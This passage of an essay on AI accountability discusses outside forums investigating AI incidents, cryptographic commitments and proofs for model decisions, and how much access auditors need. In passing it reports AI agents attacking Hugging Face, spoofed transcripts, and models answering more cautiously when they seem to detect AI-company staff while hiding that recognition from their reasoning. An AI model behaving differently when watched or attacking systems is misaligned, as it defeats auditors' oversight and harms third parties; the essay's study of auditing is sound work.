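Anthropic chose the questions, ran the tests, used language models to grade many of the results and published its own conclusions. It was unusually open about its errors, and it released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its interpretation. But outsiders can't repeat the work on the model's activations unless Anthropic gives them access to the model. In Bovens's terms, the assessment is an account that still needs a forum, meaning a person or body that can question Anthropic and pass judgment on its conduct.

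Congress is one outside body that might help find a model's mistakes. After Representative Greg Casar first requested information on August 10, his office sent a follow-up letter listing questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. One was whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. It could not truthfully have done so, because there was a fourth. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which a model had internet access. The company discovered this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and then found the fourth incident. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Casar did not need to know about the model's internals to ask the right question, and collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator helped expose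 the gap in Anthropic's account.

METR is closer to an expert forum. Earlier in the year, it read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review (METR, 2026). Anthropic agreed to an independent eight-week investigation of the incidents, with an option to extend it. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. It can question the company and judge its answers, but it needs the company's consent for access and can't impose a penalty. Any consequences would have to come from publicity, customers or governments. Bovens's definition allows for this, but a company is less accountable if it can refuse to be investigated.

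An outside investigator also has to know whether the records are genuine. METR did a similar investigation at OpenAI in August, after that company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to noze's blog post *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR worked on site for six days without payment, and 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. An investigator who trusted such transcripts could reach the wrong conclusion, as Vienna's City Council may have done when it accepted Dun & Bradstreet's account of CK's score.

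## Accountability without understanding the model

A rejected applicant may want to know only whether the lender judged her by the same rule as everyone else. A forum can settle that question without knowing why the model gave its output, and possibly without seeing the model. So an account doesn't always have to explain the model's output, contrary to a premise of the argument from transparency to accountability.

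Lepri and colleagues themselves doubt that transparency is always enough, or always desirable. People may game a rule they know. A bank may have a legitimate interest in protecting its scoring method, and the law may forbid it to publish its customers' data. Some procedures involve random choices. Some models change after every decision, so a description of them is soon out of date.

The list closely follows one in *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), an article by computer scientists and legal scholars. Gaming and confidentiality are reasons not to disclose a rule to the public, but a regulator could still study it in private. Randomness and change are harder, because someone can understand a rule completely and still not know whether the lender used it. Lepri and colleagues say only that a random procedure may produce unpredictable results. Kroll and colleagues had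 the more serious worry that an official could rerun a lottery until a friend won, and that nobody could detect this from the published code.

### Sealing the rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues want organisations to prove that they followed their rules, even when the rules stay secret. They call the goal procedural regularity, which means fixing a rule in advance and applying it in the same way to everyone. The lender could do this in three steps:

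1. Before it accepts applications, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its scorecard.
2. For each applicant, it publishes commitments to her three facts and to the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed scorecard, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed decision.

A commitment hides a file's contents and prevents the lender from changing them later. To open the commitment, the lender reveals the original file and a secret key, and anyone can check that they match it. The key has to be random because there are only eight possible sets of facts about an applicant. Without a random key, anyone could compute the commitment for each set and see which one the lender had published.

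A common way to commit to a number m is to pick a secret random number r and publish

gᵐhʳ

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a huge prime number. The lender can publish g²hʳ for the income line, ghˢ for the payments line and ghᵗ for the address line. An applicant who has the required income and a long stay at her address multiplies the commitments for those two lines:

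g²hʳ × ghᵗ = g³hʳ⁺ᵗ

The lender tells her that her score is 3 and gives her the sum r + t, but not r or t separately. She can compute g³hʳ⁺ᵗ herself and check that it matches. If the lender had scored her with different points, it could not in practice find a key that made the values match. She still doesn't know how the 3 points divide between income and address.

This simplified check reveals her score, but a full zero-knowledge proof can show that a score falls below the cut-off without revealing either number. The lender can therefore publish the proof without exposing the applicant's finances or its own scorecard.

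Since every decision refers to the same commitment, applicants can confirm that the lender used one rule for all of them. If the lender published the commitment before it knew who would apply, it also can't have designed the rule to exclude a particular person. If someone sues, a court can order the lender to reveal the rule. Such a record would have helped CK, whose explanation from Dun & Bradstreet didn't seem to match the assessment that lost her a phone contract. A lender whose model keeps changing would have to publish a new commitment for each version.

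The proof covers the calculation but not the accuracy of the inputs. If a faulty data feed turns an income of 42,000 into 42, the proof will correctly confirm that the scorecard refuses an applicant with an income of 42. The applicant can discover the error only if the lender opens the commitment to her data.

### Guarantees and lotteries

Kroll and colleagues also recommend software verification, which proves mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. For the scorecard, one line of arithmetic proves that nobody without the required income gets a loan. Verifying larger programs takes a lot of work, but researchers have done it for whole operating systems.

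A lender can give such guarantees while keeping its rule secret. It could prove, for example, that reversing an applicant's sex would not have changed her result, or that the rule doesn't use sex at all. The lender whose extra point for men never affected a decision could prove the first for every applicant but not the second, because its rule does use sex.

Machine learning makes verification harder because nobody writes the rule by hand. Someone first has to decide which properties a learned rule should have, and then design the system so that those properties can be proved. Verification also shows only that software matches its specification, which may be unlawful.

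The article's example of random choice is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the United States offers permanent residence to 50,000 people a year. The lottery program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have given different winners and nobody could check the first. Some people suspected that the government chose winners who had secretly helped American agencies, a suspicion that could put winners at risk of reprisals.

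The remedy is to derive every random choice from a single recorded number, called a seed. Anyone who has the seed, the program and the list of applicants can repeat the draw. The government must not control the seed, so officials could draw it at a public ceremony or combine numbers supplied by several organisations that don't trust one another. Officials would also have to publish a commitment to the list before the seed is chosen, because otherwise they could rearrange the applicants after seeing it. Kroll and colleagues admit that, even then, it is hard to prove that nobody has added invented applicants to the list.

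### Proofs for large models

A developer can commit to the weights of a neural network as easily as to a scorecard, and nobody has to understand the weights to check the proof. This could solve a practical problem with audits, which is that the system in use may not be the one that was audited. Kroll and colleagues report that some American polling places used updated, uncertified voting software in place of the certified version. With a commitment, users of a language model could check that the model answering them is the one an auditor tested.

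The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing proof system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's method cuts checking to about 12 milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's activations and weights along a path through the network, so it is less suitable for a company that wants to keep its weights secret.

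*NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by proving each layer of a language model separately, so that many computers can work in parallel, and checks the proofs against a commitment that identifies the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training. For a challenge of 512 tokens, proving took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, although some of these figures are estimates. Proving time grew much more slowly than model size, but Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 77 times as many as the larger of these models. At these speeds, a company could prove a sample of its model's answers or a disputed decision, but not every reply.

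### What a correct procedure leaves out

Suppose the lender's sealed scorecard gave 3 points for belonging to a favoured ethnic group and no points for anything else. The lender could still prove that it had fixed the rule in advance and applied it to everyone. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy.

A rule can also be unfair without mentioning a protected group. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to the article, argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. A proof that the lender followed its scorecard would be correct for every applicant but would not reveal that the lender approves 90% of one group and 70% of another. To find that gap, somebody has to compare the results for the two groups.

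### Audits from outside

An audit of this kind treats the model as a black box and compares its inputs with its outputs. The method is older than machine learning. Kroll and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which car dealers quoted women and minority buyers higher prices than white men, even when all the buyers used the same negotiating strategy.

In 2015, Amit Datta and colleagues applied the idea to Google with AdFisher, a program that ran automated browser experiments. It visited web pages related to a particular interest, then recorded the advertisements that followed and what Google's Ad Settings page showed about the user's profile. Lepri and colleagues recount that in some cases the advertisements changed but the settings page showed no sign of profiling. Datta's team therefore found, without access to Google's code, that Google's transparency tool gave users an incomplete picture.

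They also found that changing a user's stated gender changed the advertisements, including those for high-paying jobs. But Kroll and colleagues point out that the study could not identify the mechanism or show whether the result held beyond the data collected. Google, an advertiser or the interaction between them might have caused the difference, so the study gave a forum good reason to ask questions but didn't establish who should answer them.

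Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information, which a forum still has to understand and act on. The audit's value depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. If the methods are weak, the company can attack them instead of answering for the results. For example, data donated by real users of an online feed are harder to dismiss than data from simulated users. *Access Denied* (2025) argues that such disputes over methods arise largely because auditors get too little access.

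Access is still mostly a favour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders can often only send queries to the most advanced models, and that even this depends on the developer's discretion. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it sent three researchers, who had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

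### How much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on queries. It distinguishes black-box access from white-box access, which lets auditors inspect and modify the model's internals, and from "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

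Their main argument is that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether harmful abilities return, as they may if the developer only suppressed them. Training records may reveal shortcuts that point to likely problems.

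A developer who knows the tests can also make a model behave well on them without fixing the fault. Volkswagen did something similar when it designed engine software to defeat emissions tests. Language models may adjust their behaviour even if nobody intends it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes experiments by the research lab Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person.

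Some claims for white-box access seem too optimistic. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to show that a model doesn't flatter users according to their politics. They rightly say that if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model will probably represent something so obvious. Finding the representation would not show that it affects the answers, so the auditor would have to go back to testing the model's behaviour.

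*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access works for any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks and shows how the system would really behave. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, a question Goyal and colleagues tried to answer by experiment. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each probe's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make.

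One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the typical error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. In the lender's case, an auditor who sees 50 decisions from each group can estimate the 20-point gap in approvals only to within about 15 points. With 1,000 decisions from each group, the margin of error falls to about 3 points. Reading the scorecard would do little to reduce that margin, because the gap depends on who applies.

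Another task was to detect a developer who secretly answers a query with the model's output for a different input. Probes limited to yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they used. With full access, their chance of ranking a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one rose from 50% to roughly 69% on average. Kroll and colleagues' proofs would be a better defence, because they can establish that an output came from the committed model and the stated input without the auditor seeing any internals.

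The third task was to detect when a language model was lying. On the same measure, probes without access to any hidden layer scored 90% on average after training on 3,000 conversations. Probes with access to one hidden layer scored 92% after only 100 conversations and 98% after 3,000. Access to further layers added almost nothing. But when the probes were tested on kinds of lies absent from their training data, the average score fell from 99% to 67%, even with full access. In some cases, more access or more data made the results worse.

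These experiments weaken the idea that more access to internals is always better, but they don't refute Casper and colleagues. None of the tasks involved searching for a rare and dangerous failure, where white-box methods should help most, and the first two used small classifiers with five inputs. A regulator should ask for what its question requires. To measure unequal approval rates, it should request many decisions and reliable records of who applied. To find out whether a developer has hidden a dangerous ability, it should request the right to retrain the model.

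Auditors may need access to a company's staff as much as to its data. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to staff. But he fears that auditors who share an office and go for drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them. More access could therefore reduce the independence that Diakopoulos considers essential.

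### Looking past the model

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford question whether seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. Google's engineers had complete access to the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, but they could not say exactly where the fault was. Information can also be useless if nobody has the power to act on it, or if a company hides the important part among a large number of documents.

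They propose looking across a system, at how its people, data and technology work together, as well as inside it. At the lender, this would include the data feed, the staff who handle complaints and the loan officers. If officers quietly overrule refusals for their friends, someone who knows all eight results of the scorecard will still be wrong about who gets a loan. Understanding the whole model is then only component-level understanding of the lending system, and a court or regulator has to judge the lending system.

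This is a good argument against examining only the model, but a weaker one against looking inside it. Watching how staff and customers used the scorecard would not have revealed the extra point for men while that point had no effect on decisions.

Joshua Kroll, lead author of *Accountable Algorithms*, argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that people can understand any system through its design and purpose, and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Someone chose to build it, decided what it was for and judged that it worked well enough to use. A responsible organisation keeps records of these choices, including the alternatives it rejected and the tests it ran. If an organisation uses a system that it can't show to be adequate, Kroll calls this malpractice rather than an unavoidable result of complexity.

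A model can predict well and still fail this kind of review. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to score borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Good clothes may correlate with high income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily dress up to raise their scores. A reviewer could reject the model for these reasons without knowing how it combines its inputs.

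Outcomes can be just as informative. Although the COMPAS formula was secret, ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll attributes the disparity to the two groups' different arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone. A court can question that requirement directly because the designers chose it.

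On Kroll's view, the lender could not excuse a harmful neural network by saying that nobody understands its weights. The lender would have to show why the network was suitable, how it was tested and what happened to the people who were refused loans. Knowing what the network's parts do could help the lender show this, but the lender would be responsible either way. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 fits this view, because its most useful finding concerned the company's choice of which version to release.

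The claim that systems can always be understood is still too broad. Kroll concedes that the people who need design records usually can't get them. A general-purpose language model has no single purpose to test it against, so it is harder to say what would count as adequate. The lender's records might also justify its choice of a network without showing why the network refused one applicant. Kroll thinks a right to individual explanations is a poor remedy for opacity, partly because it does nothing about unfairness between groups. But the applicant may have such a right under EU law, and the lender can't satisfy it by sending her the design records.
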